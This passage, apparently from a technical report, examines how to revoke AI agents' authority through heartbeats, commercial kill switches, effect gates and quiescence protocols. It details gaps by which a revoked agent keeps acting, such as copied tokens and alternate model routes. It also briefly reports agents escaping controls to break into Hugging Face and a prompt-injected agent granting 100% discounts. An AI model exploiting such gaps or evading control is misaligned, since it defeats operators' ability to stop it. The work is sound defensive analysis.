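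Deochake measured a window of 50 seconds when the gateway's clock was 10 seconds behind, and 70 seconds when it was 30 seconds behind. An ordinary computer clock drifts by about 1.7 seconds a day if nothing corrects it. A gateway cut off from its time source for a week could therefore be 12 seconds slow, extending the 40-second window to 52 seconds. After about 17 days the error could exceed the 30-second maximum age, and Deochake says the guarantee then no longer holds.

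An attacker might also keep setting the gateway's clock back to make an expired heartbeat look fresh. Deochake assumes that the clocks stay synchronised, but also that the attacker can intercept and alter any network traffic. These assumptions conflict if the gateway gets its time over the same network without verifying the source.

The check for future heartbeats also causes problems in normal operation when the gateway's clock is slow. If the clock is one second behind, each new heartbeat will appear to come from the future for the first second of every interval. The agent can present its previous heartbeat during that second, or the gateway's owner can allow a small tolerance.

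For isolated sites without reliable clocks, Deochake tested a version that replaces the time with a counter. The gateway accepts a heartbeat only if its number is higher than the last one it received, but not too much higher. Because a counter does not measure elapsed time, an agent could save an unused heartbeat and present it days later, provided the gateway had received nothing newer.

### False refusals and longer windows

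Any agent that misses enough heartbeats loses its authority, even if nobody meant to revoke it. Deochake simulated 100 sub-agents over 100 ten-second intervals and counted how often a legitimate agent lacked a recent heartbeat. With a 30-second maximum age, losing 1% of heartbeats caused 0.01% of requests to fail, losing 10% caused 0.15%, and losing 30% caused 1.24%.

Deochake notes that an agent must miss four heartbeats in a row before the gateway refuses it. At 10% loss, the chance of that is 0.01%, well below the 0.15% in the simulation. The difference probably comes from new agents. About one in ten would miss its first heartbeat and have nothing to present until another arrived, which adds about 0.11% over 100 intervals. If this explanation is right, giving each agent a heartbeat with its credential would prevent most of the false refusals.

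A longer maximum age reduces false refusals but gives a revoked agent more time to act. Deochake found that, at 10% loss, raising the maximum age from 10 to 30 seconds cut false refusals from 1.11% to 0.15%. The change also raised the limit on how long a revoked agent could keep acting from 20 to 40 seconds, not counting clock error.

Issuing heartbeats in advance has a similar drawback. If an agent already holds heartbeats for the next three intervals when its parent stops, it can keep working for up to 30 seconds longer, which raises the 41-second limit to 71 seconds. Deochake says operators can still revoke the agent sooner by changing the heartbeat key, but that again requires updating every gateway.

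The simulation treats heartbeat losses as independent, but an outage stops all heartbeats at once. Data on Chubby, a Google service that helps programs coordinate, gives some idea of how long real interruptions last. *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* (Burrows, 2006) reports 61 outages in the equivalent of 700 days of operation by one installation, 52 of which lasted less than 30 seconds. If a heartbeat source behaved similarly, agents with a 30-second maximum age would keep working through most interruptions but could all stop about once every 78 days.

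In the AWS outage of October 2025, the database fault lasted more than two and a half hours. No reasonable heartbeat window would have covered it, because a window that long would let a revoked agent keep access for longer than an ordinary one-hour token would.

Chubby's way of handling short outages would suit agents better. Its leases normally last 12 seconds. When one runs out, the program using it enters a 45-second grace period, during which Chubby's software holds back the program's requests but keeps its session open. If contact returns in time, the program continues where it left off. Deochake also proposes a grace period, but agents can keep acting during it, so each extra ten-second interval adds ten seconds to the revocation window.

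Developers have to plan for these pauses, but Burrows found that they tended to treat Chubby as if it were always available. One team's system began recovery work lasting tens of minutes on hundreds of machines whenever Chubby replaced its main server. Redshift's automation similarly prolonged its loss of service.

### Several routes and an independent source

Sending each heartbeat by two routes helps when one of them is unreliable. If each route independently loses 1% of messages, both will lose the same heartbeat only one time in 10,000. Agents can also pass heartbeats to each other. In a simulation with 100 agents, Deochake found that forwarding to three others left 11% of agents permanently out of reach, while forwarding to five reached all of them. But extra routes don't help if the parent has stopped signing, and two routes that rely on the same DNS or network equipment can fail together.

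The manufacturer would gain more by signing the heartbeats itself. It could run a small signing server in the factory, with its own login and internet connection, and have the gateway refuse any order without a recent heartbeat from that server. If the manufacturer were locked out of the platform, or the platform were breached, the duty manager could switch off the purchasing agent's heartbeats, and the agent would lose its authority within 41 seconds. Heartbeats from the platform cannot provide this out-of-band path.

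The gateway's owner would then have to decide whether to also require the platform's heartbeat. Requiring both would stop the agent if the platform went down, but an outage at either source could then halt purchasing. If each was down for nine hours a year at different times, purchasing would stop for 18 hours. Accepting either heartbeat would prevent nearly all of these stoppages, but an intruder on the platform could then keep the agent working after the manager switched off the factory's signer. The factory's heartbeat therefore has to be required. The platform's could be optional for small repeat orders and required for large payments.

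A single signing server could also fail. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (Metere, 2026) describes a system for supercomputers in which four coordinators share the decision to let an agent keep running. A supervisor program beside each agent sends heartbeats to the coordinators, rather than receiving them, and gets a short lease in return if at least three coordinators agree. If the lease runs out, the supervisor pauses the agent.

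The supervisor measures each lease on its own clock, starting when it sends the heartbeat, so its clock does not need to show the same time as the coordinators' clocks. This works because the supervisor both sends the heartbeat and enforces the lease. An outside gateway could not time leases this way with Deochake's heartbeats, because it does not observe when the parent sends them.

Metere tested what happens when coordinators fail while jobs are running. When one of the four failed, a simulation with 16 processes continued without pausing. In another test, 16 AI agents held ten-second leases when Metere shut down two coordinators. All 16 agents paused within eight seconds, along with the programs they had started. They resumed about two seconds after the coordinators restarted, and all finished.

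Requiring three coordinators to agree also prevents an intruder who controls only one from renewing an agent's lease. But the coordinators renew leases automatically unless the hardware reports tampering, so an operator still has to order the removal of an agent that misbehaves on a healthy machine. Metere ran all four coordinators on one computer, so the test shows that the software handles the loss of a coordinator, but not that coordinators in different places would fail independently.

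## Commercial kill switches from Okta, CrowdStrike and Microsoft

A company that does not want to build its own heartbeat signer can buy a kill switch, the usual sales term for a control that stops an AI agent. Okta's switch stops an agent from getting new tokens, and CrowdStrike's cuts the agent off from its language model. Microsoft's identity service, Entra ID, can make some services reject a token before it expires.

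The platform that launched the agent determines whether any of these switches counts as an out-of-band path. If the purchasing agent's platform uses Okta to issue tokens, Okta's switch is part of the ordinary path and fails with it. If the agent runs on Microsoft's cloud and the manufacturer buys CrowdStrike's switch separately, that switch may still work when Microsoft fails, provided the administrators don't log in to CrowdStrike with their Microsoft accounts.

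### Okta

The kill switch in Okta for AI Agents, a product for managing agents' identities, is a manual procedure. An administrator disables the agent's record, the application linked to it and the authorization server that issues its tokens. The agent then can't get new tokens, but Okta says existing ones remain valid until they expire or an administrator revokes them.

The purchasing agent could therefore have kept ordering parts until 11:00, unless the administrator also revoked its access token and the ordering gateway queried Okta.

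An administrator who disables the authorization server first may have nowhere to send revocation requests, which normally go to that server. It is probably safer to disable the record and the application, revoke the tokens, and then disable the server last. Disabling the server also prevents any other application that gets its tokens there from renewing them. A company should try the whole sequence on a test agent and time it.

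Okta's kill switch has no automatic triggers, even for policy violations or obviously abnormal behaviour, though Okta plans to add them. For now, it tells customers who need a fast response to set up monitoring alerts and keep written instructions for staff. At night, someone has to wake up, notice the alert and log in before the procedure can begin.

The procedure also depends on Okta's service, which may handle the administrator's own login too.

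### CrowdStrike

CrowdStrike, whose Falcon security software runs on its customers' computers, launched its AI Kill Switch on 3 November 2026. Accounts of what the switch does differ. According to EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026), it blocks an agent's access to its models through CrowdStrike's AI gateway or another vendor's gateway connected to the agent. CrowdStrike was still developing controls for endpoints (the computers that people and agents work on), cloud systems, identities, online software and browsers. It planned to add termination on endpoints soon but gave no date.

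CrowdStrike (2026) says on its product page that the switch already terminates agents through the Falcon sensor, a monitoring program on each computer. But the page ends with a notice that it may discuss unreleased features and that customers should base purchases on what is currently available. CrowdStrike's announcement (2026) describes control over model access and a "foundation" for wider containment, which matches EconoTimes's account. A company buying the switch in November 2026 should have counted only on the gateway block.

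An authorised administrator triggers the switch, and the system records each use in an audit trail, according to the press release quoted in Slashdot's *Can CrowdStrike's New 'AI Kill Switch' Shut Down Rogue AI Agents?* (2026).

Blocking the model stops an agent because the agent's program depends on the model for each decision. The program sends the goal and the results so far to the model, which returns the next step. The program carries out that step and sends the new results back. Without the model's output, the purchasing agent can't choose another part to buy.

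But the block leaves the agent's tokens valid, so a thief who has copied one can still use it without the model. Work that needs no further decisions from the model also continues. For example, a script the model has already written to place 200 repeat orders can run to the end.

An agent can carry on as before if it has another route to a model. It may hold a key for connecting directly to the model's provider, a sub-agent may use a different gateway, or it could run a model on its own machine. *CrowdStrike's 5 Biggest Moves At Fal.Con 2026 Europe* (Alspach, 2026) quotes CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, as saying at the launch event that "frontier and open-weight models are literally everywhere". Kurtz was talking about attackers, but anyone can download an open-weight model, and a gateway can't block a model that the agent reaches without using the network.

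The manufacturer could close the direct route by keeping the provider's keys only at the gateway and blocking all other connections to model providers. If the model runs on the agent's own machine, the manufacturer would need a control on that machine. CrowdStrike has a separate feature that restricts which agents may run on the endpoints it manages, but it wouldn't cover a server that CrowdStrike doesn't manage.

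A gateway block works without help from the platform that launched the agent, but only if the agent's requests to the model pass through the customer's gateway. A hosted product like Drift may call its model from the vendor's own servers, where the customer has no gateway.

### How Entra gets a token rejected early

Entra ID, formerly Azure Active Directory, issues tokens for Microsoft's online services and many others. An ordinary access token lasts 60 or 90 minutes, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026). Continuous access evaluation, or CAE, lets a service stop accepting a token sooner. Microsoft first enabled it in 2022 for Exchange Online, SharePoint Online and Teams, its email, document and chat services. CAE works like this:

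1. The client asks Entra for a token and declares, with the value "cp1", that it can handle having the token rejected before it expires.
2. Entra issues a token with that value in a field called xms_cc.
3. An administrator disables the client's account, and Entra notifies the services that take part in CAE.
4. The client presents the token. The service rejects it, although the signature and expiry time are valid, and returns a claims challenge, which directs the client to go back to Entra.
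5. Entra finds that the account is disabled and refuses to issue another token.

CAE notifies the service when access has been revoked, which a local check can't detect, so the service doesn't have to query the issuer on every request. Other companies can send similar notices using an open standard for security events, which the Keycloak experiments use. Collab365's *Risky Entra apps can lose access tokens within minutes* (2026) reports that revocation can take effect within minutes, but it only summarises Microsoft's guidance, so a company that needs a firm figure should measure the delay itself.

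Because a service can reject these tokens early, Microsoft lets them last 24 hours instead of the ordinary one hour. The longer lifetime keeps people working if Entra fails, but revocation then depends on Entra's notice reaching the service. If the purchasing agent received a 24-hour token at 10:00 and Entra went down at 10:05, nobody could disable the account at 10:10, so Entra would send no notice. The token would work for another 23 hours and 50 minutes, compared with 50 minutes for a one-hour token.

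Office 365 for IT Pros decoded a token from Microsoft's command-line tools to see whether it supported early rejection, and found the xms_cc field. A company can check its agents' tokens the same way, preferably with an offline decoder to keep the live token private.

### Which agents these features cover

Entra represents an application with a service principal, a type of account for software. A managed identity is a service principal for software on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, with credentials that Azure manages. An agent can also work through a person's login session. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities* and its guide to the backup authentication system, which can renew tokens during an outage, describe different treatment for these identities.

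| How the agent signs in | Early rejection through CAE | Backup during an outage |
|---|---|---|
| Service principal for the company's own application | Only for requests to Microsoft Graph | No |
| Service principal for an outside vendor's application | No | No |
| Managed identity | No | Yes |
| A person's session | At services that take part | In supported applications the person used recently |

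Managed identities are the hardest to revoke. The backup system helps them keep working through an outage, and CAE can't revoke their access tokens before they expire, even when Entra is working normally. To stop an agent with a managed identity, an administrator has to remove its permissions at each service it uses or shut down the machine it runs on.

Microsoft Graph, the interface to email, files and other data in Microsoft 365, is the only service that rejects tokens before they expire for service principals of a company's own applications. The ordering gateway isn't part of Graph. If the purchasing agent had one token for reading email through Graph and another for placing orders, disabling its account at 10:10 would soon stop it from reading email, but it could still place orders until the second token expired.

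These controls do not cover an application like Drift. Microsoft lists only a company's own line-of-business applications as covered by CAE. An administrator can also block applications that Entra marks as risky, but Microsoft excludes outside vendors' online software, managed identities and applications that serve several organisations from that policy.

For a service principal that CAE covers, Entra sends the notice when somebody disables or deletes the account, or when Microsoft's risk-detection service rates it as high risk. Office 365 for IT Pros explains that an administrator can also mark the account as compromised with a single command, Confirm-MgRiskyServicePrincipalCompromised. The administrator also needs the blocking policy to stop the application from signing in again.

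Developers have to opt in to CAE, so a thief with the agent's own secret could probably ask Entra for a token without declaring cp1. The thief would then get an ordinary token, which a service would accept for up to 60 or 90 minutes after an administrator disabled the account. Microsoft's list of supported identities also doesn't mention Entra Agent ID, its newer identity product for AI agents, so a company that uses Agent ID should disable a test agent and see how long each service keeps accepting it.

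### How Entra keeps sessions alive in an outage

Microsoft has worked to make Entra outages rare. Virtualization Review (2026) describes 117 isolated units, each carrying at most 2% of the traffic, so a fault in one doesn't affect the rest. Microsoft reported in May 2025 that Entra had met its target of 99.99% availability for 40 months. That target allows a little over four minutes of failure in a 30-day month. However, it covers authentication, and an administrator revoking an agent also needs to be able to change its account.

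If Entra's main service fails, its backup authentication system takes over. Microsoft's *Advancing service resilience in Azure Active Directory with its backup authentication service* compares this system to a backup generator. While Entra is healthy, the backup system copies information about successful logins. During an outage, it uses that information to issue new tokens for existing sessions, which account for more than 90% of Entra's authentications.

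The backup system doesn't start new sessions. A person must have logged in to the same application from the same device within the previous three days, and must not have had a revocation event, such as a password change, since then. These precautions are sensible but could lock out the person who needs to stop an agent. Companies keep break-glass accounts unused until an emergency, so these accounts would normally fail the three-day test. Meanwhile, an agent with a managed identity could keep renewing its credentials.

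Revocations made before the outage should hold. Microsoft says Entra's backup authentication system subscribes to the same revocation events as continuous access evaluation (CAE), so a user whose token Entra has already revoked can't sign in through it. An administrator who wants to revoke access during the outage would probably have to wait for the main service to return, since Microsoft describes the backup system as handling authentications, not account changes.

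The backup system also can't recheck certificate revocation lists, so it relies on the result from the last time it copied the session. Microsoft therefore advises administrators to revoke the session itself if they need to end someone's access before that copy expires.

### The setting that decides between access and revocation

Companies use Conditional Access policies in Entra to decide who may open an application and what proof of identity they must give. During an outage, the backup system can't look up some of the facts these policies depend on, including a person's current groups, roles, location and risk rating. If a setting called resilience defaults is on, the backup system uses the facts recorded at the start of the session; otherwise it denies access.

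Suppose the purchasing agent works through an employee's session, in an application that the backup system supports. The manufacturer has a policy that blocks any account in a group called "suspended". At 10:10 an administrator adds the employee's account to the group, and at 10:12 Entra's main service fails. When the agent's token expires at 11:00, the backup system checks whether the account was in the group when the session began. It wasn't, so the agent gets a new token if resilience defaults are on.

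With resilience defaults off, the backup system denies access to the agent and to everyone else who uses that application, because it can't check who is in the group. Microsoft warns customers about this and suggests applying such a policy to named users instead of groups or roles.

Microsoft turns the setting on for every policy and recommends leaving it on. That seems right for most of a company's applications, since outages are rare and one that stops everyone from working is certain to do harm. An administrator can turn it off for a single policy, most obviously the one protecting payments, but must do so before an outage. Disabling a suspect account is also better than moving it between groups, because disabling is a revocation event, and the backup system takes account of those.

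Some companies make people log in again every hour, but that rule can't be relied on to end an agent's session during an outage, because Microsoft's guidance on it is inconsistent. Microsoft's page on resilience defaults gives an example in which the backup system extends the session despite the rule, while its guide to the backup system lists the rule among those that don't support the backup.

Customers can't answer such questions by testing, because Microsoft doesn't let them run their own drills with the backup system. Microsoft tests the system monthly, but doesn't include every customer every month. Entra's sign-in logs record which tokens came from the backup system, so a company can check afterward whether an agent got one.

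### Controls in a separate trust domain

A trust domain is a group of systems under the same administrators and keys, so an intruder who takes over one can probably send commands to the others. Microsoft runs its backup authentication system on separate equipment and network paths, but inside its own cloud. This protects customers against outages but not against an intruder who has taken over their administrator accounts, because the backup system follows those administrators' settings.

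Once CrowdStrike's sensor can terminate agents, it will do so from the machine where the agent is running, so an agent that gained full control of that machine might be able to interfere with the sensor. Gartner analyst Apeksha Kaushik, quoted by Slashdot, listed the possible compromise of "the agent or security infrastructure" among the limits of a kill switch.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes the Open Agent Safety Platform, which the chip company NVIDIA announced in September 2026. The platform confines each agent to a sandbox, a restricted environment enforced by the core of the operating system. If an agent tries to get out, separate hardware can quarantine it. An agent that broke out and took over the operating system would still not control that hardware.

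This design deals with an agent that attacks its surroundings, but the purchasing agent in the example stays in its sandbox and orders the wrong parts with a valid token. For separate hardware to stop this agent, an administrator would need a way to order the quarantine by hand. If that order had to go through the platform's login, the hardware, though independent of the agent, would still depend on the platform. Quarantine also can't revoke a token that somebody has copied to another machine.

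### One switch and an agent on many systems

Critics object that no single switch can contain an agent spread over many systems. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* argues that powerful AI runs across many computers and that "there's no single plug to pull". It describes how OpenAI's agents escaped their controls and worked together to break into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Bhakti Pitre, who manages AI security products at the business-software company ServiceNow, similarly told Anthony (2026), in an interview for *ServiceNow says AI agent kill switches need business context*, that no one vendor sees every layer an agent touches.

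The objection holds for switches that act on the agent's process. If the purchasing agent has copies on 50 machines, someone has to find all 50. A switch at the service receiving the requests avoids that search, because every copy has to place orders through the same gateway. The manufacturer needs one switch for each service through which the agent could do serious damage.

MuleSoft, a Salesforce company that connects business systems, takes a similar approach. According to Axios, MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch blocks the credentials an agent needs, and the company says the block holds even if the agent tries to evade it. That is plausible for credentials MuleSoft can control, but the block would not cover an API key that a developer pasted into the agent's settings. Even a company that runs a credential broker therefore still needs the inventory described after the Drift breach.

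When there are many kill switches, someone has to use them all, possibly in the middle of the night, and each may have a different login. The duty manager's laptop should therefore have a short list of the services where an agent can spend money or destroy data, with the most dangerous at the top.

### Pausing an agent or cutting it off

Some vendors argue that a kill switch should offer more options than on and off. Pitre suggests pausing and investigating an agent that merely stops producing results. But if an attacker has used prompt injection on an agent that may offer discounts of 10%, and it has begun offering 100%, Pitre says "you need to pull the plug". The argument is a good one, although ServiceNow gains if customers accept that they need this context, because it sells a product that maps agents to the business processes that rely on them.

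An abrupt stop can leave work half done. SailPoint, which makes software for managing employees' access, warns in *Continuous Access Evaluation* that if an administrator disables the service principal while the software is collecting account records, the whole operation fails. Rerunning that job would mainly take time, but an agent stopped halfway through moving stock records from one database to another might leave the same stock recorded twice, or not at all.

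MuleSoft lets an operator stop one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account. CrowdStrike's product chief, AJ Shipley, describes a similar range of options in response to the complaint that kill switches are blunt. Alspach quotes him as saying that a person can act with "surgical precision" or shut down all AI until it is safe to run again.

However, choosing among these options takes time and information, which may be scarce in an emergency. The map of which processes depend on an agent may be stored on the platform that has just failed. An agent selling stock at a 100% discount does more damage the longer people discuss a proportionate response. Waiting for an automatic monitor to decide is also risky. In one test reported by Axios, Anthropic's monitoring missed 20 of 40 simulated attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight in all ten.

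Axios reports that after an alert, OpenAI's responders must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The manufacturer could use the same rule to decide under pressure, but with a shorter limit, because 30 minutes is too long for an agent that spends money.

Two commands are probably enough for the out-of-band path. One would make the gateway refuse the agent's new orders and hold its payments, while still letting the agent read catalogues and finish writing its records. The other would make the gateway refuse everything from the agent. The duty manager could send the milder command on suspicion alone, since the company can undo it, and then investigate. Neither command reverses an order that has already gone out, a limit Kaushik also notes for kill switches in general.

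The table compares the products as they stood in November 2026. Some of the dependencies are inferences from where each product acts.

| Product | Point of enforcement | Dependencies | What remains active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Okta for AI Agents | The issuer, which stops granting tokens | Okta's service and an administrator's login | Existing tokens until they expire or someone revokes them |
| CrowdStrike AI Kill Switch | The gateway between the agent and its model | Model requests that pass through a connected gateway; an administrator's login | Tokens, scripts already running, and agents with another route to a model |
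| Microsoft Entra CAE | The service receiving the token, which for service principals means only Microsoft Graph | Entra's ability to record the revocation and notify the service; tokens that declare cp1 | Managed identities, outside vendors' applications, and access to services that don't take part |
| MuleSoft Agent Kill Switch | The credentials the agent needs | MuleSoft's service and an operator's login | Credentials outside MuleSoft's control |
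| NVIDIA Open Agent Safety Platform | The sandbox, and separate hardware that can quarantine the agent | An agent that runs inside the sandbox; a working connection to the hardware | Copied tokens, and sub-agents on other machines |

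## Queued and in-progress work that outlives a revoked credential

Kill switches and expiring heartbeats stop new requests, but not work that another system has already accepted. The payment for the bearings the purchasing agent ordered still leaves the account at 18:00, even if the duty manager has already revoked the agent's tokens and stopped its process.

The payment goes through because no step at 18:00 uses the agent's token. The gateway checked the token once, at 10:05, and then wrote a record in the payment queue with the supplier's account number and the amount. At 18:00 a payment program reads the record and signs in to the bank with its own credentials. Its developers assumed that anything in the queue already had approval. To stop the payment, someone has to remove the record or make the program check whether the agent still has authority.

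Emptying the queue would miss other unfinished work, such as a tool call in progress, a scheduled job or a message travelling between two systems. Some harmful actions also don't exist yet when the manager looks. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to contain a fault that spreads through a group of agents. When the alarm came, 76 harmful actions were still preventable. The agents had issued only one of them, and the other 75 would have come from tasks that had not yet run.

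### Effects that land after a reported stop

Developers usually build agents with a framework, a software library that runs the model's tool calls and has controls for cancelling a run or limiting its time. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six open-source frameworks to see whether these controls keep tool calls from taking effect.

Khan used small programs with no language model, so the results depended only on the framework. Each program ran a tool that added a line to a log where a real tool would do something irreversible, such as handing over an email for delivery. Khan then cancelled the run, or let a deadline pass, while the tool was working. A framework failed if the line appeared in the log after the framework had reported the stop. The results were the same in at least three separate environments.

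| Framework | After a cancellation | After a timeout |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Late effect from a tool on a worker thread; none from an asynchronous tool | Late effect |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Late effect from a tool on a worker thread | No late effect |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Late effect from a tool on a worker thread; none from an asynchronous tool | Late effect |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Late effect from a tool on a worker thread; none from an asynchronous tool | No late effect from an asynchronous tool; refuses to set a time limit on other tools |
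| CrewAI | Late effect from a tool on a worker thread | Reports the timeout only after the tool has finished and its effect has landed |
| LangGraph.js | Late effect even from an asynchronous tool | Late effect |

In every framework, a tool could still take effect after a cancellation in at least one arrangement. In Python, this depended on how the tool ran, because Python can interrupt an asynchronous tool whenever it pauses to wait for something but can't interrupt a worker thread, a separate line of work inside the same program. LangGraph.js runs on JavaScript, which can't interrupt asynchronous work either. An operator who presses "cancel" usually can't tell which kind of tool is running.

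The timeout results for LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework are less serious than they look, because neither framework had its own time limit for a run and Khan imposed a deadline from outside. The tests show that late effects can happen, but they don't measure how often.

A single tool call may contain many steps. *Nexus* (2026) describes an experiment in which cancellation was requested after the third step of a twelve-step task. A version that checked for cancellation before each step stopped there, while a version without the check finished all twelve steps, eight or nine of them after the system had responded to the cancellation. Developers can add such checks to their own tools, but not easily to tools they buy.

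Moving agents to a durable-execution engine, which records each completed step so that a crashed job can resume without repeating it, may not solve the problem. Khan tested Temporal, a well-known engine of this kind, and found that it didn't repeat completed work, but actions still took effect after both cancellations and timeouts. According to Temporal's documentation, the engine delivers a cancellation only to a tool that regularly reports its progress. The same tool stopped in time when it reported its progress and kept running when it didn't.

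Khan also searched the frameworks' public issue trackers and found 13 incidents, reported by other people, of stop controls failing. Eleven involved approval pauses or work repeated after a pause, and two involved cancellation. In one of the cancellation incidents, part of a LangGraph agent kept running after its run was cancelled. In the other, a LlamaIndex workflow ran to completion after a cancellation or timeout, although LlamaIndex had passed Khan's own timeout test. Thirteen is a minimum, because operators who are told that a run has stopped have little reason to check whether it did anything afterwards.

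### A gate in front of every effect

Khan's solution is an effect gate called SoundGate, a small program that runs separately from the framework. Each tool gets a wrapper, a few lines of code that ask the gate for permission immediately before the tool acts:

1. The wrapper sends the gate the run's identifier, a key for this particular action, and a note of whether the action needs a person's approval.
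2. The gate refuses if somebody has cancelled the run, if it has already released the same action, or if a person has rejected the action.
3. If the action needs approval, the gate holds it until a person decides. Otherwise the gate releases it.
4. The wrapper performs the action only after a release.

A tool on a worker thread may keep computing after a cancellation, but the gate blocks the tool if it then tries to act. Khan reran the cancellations that had failed in all six frameworks with the gate in place, and no action took effect after its cancellation.

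If the gate checks only the step that queues the payment, it will release that step at 10:05 and be unable to stop the payment at 18:00. Khan recommends a separate check for each stage that has an outside effect. The manufacturer's payment program should therefore send the gate a second request at 18:00, with the identifier of the run that ordered the bearings. This works only if the queue stores that identifier with each payment.

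The gate adds little delay. A request from a Python program on the same machine took about 53 microseconds. In 20 simulated customer-service conversations, the gate released all 20 changes that the agent tried to make, adding a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each. If the gate saves every decision to disk before replying, so that a crash can't erase a cancellation, each request takes about 7 to 11 milliseconds, which is still negligible for a payment.

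The Python wrapper is only 22 lines long. Khan acknowledges that it takes more work to find every tool in a company's software that can cause an effect. The gate controls only the effects that pass through it, so if a developer forgets to wrap a tool, that tool can still act after a cancellation without any warning.

To guard against this, Khan had the Linux operating system block the tools' network connections to everything except the gate. If developers forget to route a tool through the gate, it fails with an error the first time it tries to act, so they are likely to find the mistake during testing. The company would also need a program beside the gate to carry out the actions the gate releases, since the tools would have no outside connection. Tools that act through shared files or memory need further restrictions, which Khan also tested.

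### When the gate is down

If the gate doesn't respond, the wrapper has to fail closed. When Khan killed the gate partway through a session, the wrapper refused the next action. After a restart, the gate restored its record of released actions and cancelled runs from its log. Reloading a log of 1.7 million events took between 1.7 and 3.3 seconds.

The gate doesn't save actions that are waiting for approval, so tools have to submit them again after a crash. If the log is damaged anywhere except in its last entry, the gate won't start until somebody repairs the log. This prevents the gate from losing a cancellation, but a faulty disk could halt purchasing.

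Running several copies of the gate reduces that risk. Khan ran three and killed the one in charge. Another took over within 1.9 seconds and still blocked a repeat of an action the first had released. Khan tried this only once, with all three copies on one computer. With a simulated round-trip network delay of 10 milliseconds, a decision took about 21 milliseconds, so a company could probably keep the copies in different buildings without noticeably slowing its payments.

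A gate hosted in the platform's own cloud account would not be an out-of-band path, and neither would a credential broker hosted there. A platform outage would stop every payment, including legitimate ones, while during a lockout the gate would keep releasing the agent's payments.

The manufacturer should therefore run the gate next to its payment system, with a network connection and administrator login that don't depend on the platform. The duty manager also needs the run identifiers of the purchasing agent and its sub-agents, which belong in the offline inventory. Khan's gate requires a code made with a secret key for each approval or rejection, and the manufacturer should require equally strong proof for a cancellation.

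### Retiring an agent's authority across several services

A single gate covers the payment system, but the purchasing agent may also have orders with suppliers, jobs in a scheduler and sub-agents on other platforms. Zhu and Wang propose a protocol to check whether any of this work can still have an effect. If none of it can, they call the agent's authority quiescent.

The protocol starts from the root authority, the original grant from which the agent and its sub-agents get their permissions. Each root has a version number called an epoch.

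1. Retire the root. A ledger records that the current epoch has ended, and issuers may no longer create or extend authority under it. The same entry fixes the list of services to check and the list of messages already sent between them under the old epoch.
2. Find everything that still relies on the old epoch, including tokens, sub-agents, queued messages, scheduled jobs and reservations.
3. Place a fence at each service that can cause effects. The service then refuses any new effect under the old epoch, and issues a receipt for each unfinished or recent one that it accepted before the fence.
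4. Account for the messages in transit. Each has a unique number, and the receiving service must show that it accepted or refused the message, or that the message expired.
5. Collect a signed report from each service and combine the reports into one verdict.

Services don't all set their fences at the same time, so a service may accept an order after the root is retired but before its own fence is in place. Each service determines whether the order or the fence came first from their positions in its own log, so the services' clocks don't have to agree.

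Checking each service separately would miss messages in transit. The ordering gateway might correctly report that it has no work left just after sending a payment, and the payment system might report the same just before the payment arrives. Comparing the number of messages sent and received could also mislead, because one lost message and one duplicate would cancel out. The protocol therefore matches sent and received messages one by one.

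The verdict is "quiescent" if every fence is in place and the services have accounted for all the old work. It is "not quiescent" if there is evidence that some work can still act, and "indeterminate" if evidence is missing or contradictory. If a query goes unanswered, the verdict never changes to "quiescent" just because time has passed.

If the payment system sets its fence at 10:20 and marks the bearing payment as refused, the duty manager can get a verdict of "quiescent" more than seven hours before the payment run. If nobody can reach the payment system, the verdict is "indeterminate", and the manager knows to phone the bank before 18:00. The manager learns much less from an HTTP 200 response to a revocation request. The Keycloak experiments, described later, divide completion into six stages for a similar reason.

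### What the late-effect tests found

Zhu and Wang tested the protocol with a worker program that had scheduled an effect before anyone tried to stop it. The worker acknowledged a cancellation and then attempted the effect anyway.

| What the controller had done | Result of the late effect |
|---|---|
| Cancelled the task | Accepted in 2 of 2 cases |
| Retired the root and cancelled the task | Accepted in 1 of 1 |
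| Retired the root, placed a fence and cancelled the task | Rejected in 2 of 2 |
| Restarted the ledger after placing the fence | Rejected in 1 of 1 |
| Placed the fence while another process held an out-of-date copy of the ledger | Rejected in 1 of 1 |

These seven cases were part of a set of 17, all of which had the outcome Zhu and Wang expected. The set also included services with no fence and messages still in transit, none of which led to a false "quiescent" verdict. A separately written checker agreed with all 17 results and rejected 44 records that Zhu and Wang had deliberately falsified.

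These results show that the software follows its design, but the tests were small and contacted no outside service. A real bank or supplier would have to build its own fence and produce the receipts. Still, the tests show that retiring the root did not stop the worker's effect unless the service also had a fence to refuse it. Retiring the root prevents new grants of authority, much as Okta's kill switch prevents new tokens.

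The ledger and the program that coordinates the fences must run outside the platform, as must the gate. The proof that a "quiescent" verdict is correct assumes that nobody has compromised the ledger, the signing keys or the services' fences.

### A sub-agent with two parents

Revoking an agent usually means revoking its sub-agents too, but a sub-agent may also work for another agent. Suppose the manufacturer's maintenance agent, which plans repairs, shares the quote collector with the purchasing agent. If the duty manager revokes the purchasing agent and everything below it, the maintenance agent can no longer get a quote when a pump breaks.

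Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose a rule for such cases. They treat each delegation as a link from one agent to another. An agent keeps its authority if at least one unbroken chain of links still connects it to a trusted starting point, such as the manufacturer's own authorisation. If G is the full set of links and e is the link being withdrawn, the agents to revoke are:

reach(G) − reach(G without e)

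Here "reach" means all the agents connected to a trusted starting point. The quote collector is also linked to the maintenance agent, so it keeps working when the purchasing agent's link to it is withdrawn. The sub-agent that places repeat orders has no parent except the purchasing agent, so it loses its authority when the purchasing agent does.

Liu, Yu and Jiang ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, 20 times each, and replayed the withdrawal of individual links. In 320 cases the affected agent had another parent. Their rule preserved all 320 agents, while cutting the whole branch revoked all of them. This result follows from the rule, so it confirms that the software works but doesn't show how often agents have more than one parent. They also extracted 47 diagrams from 28 outside applications, showing how each application's parts connect. In 31 of these, at least one part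 had more than one parent. The diagrams show the order in which programs run rather than grants of authority, but they suggest that sharing is common.

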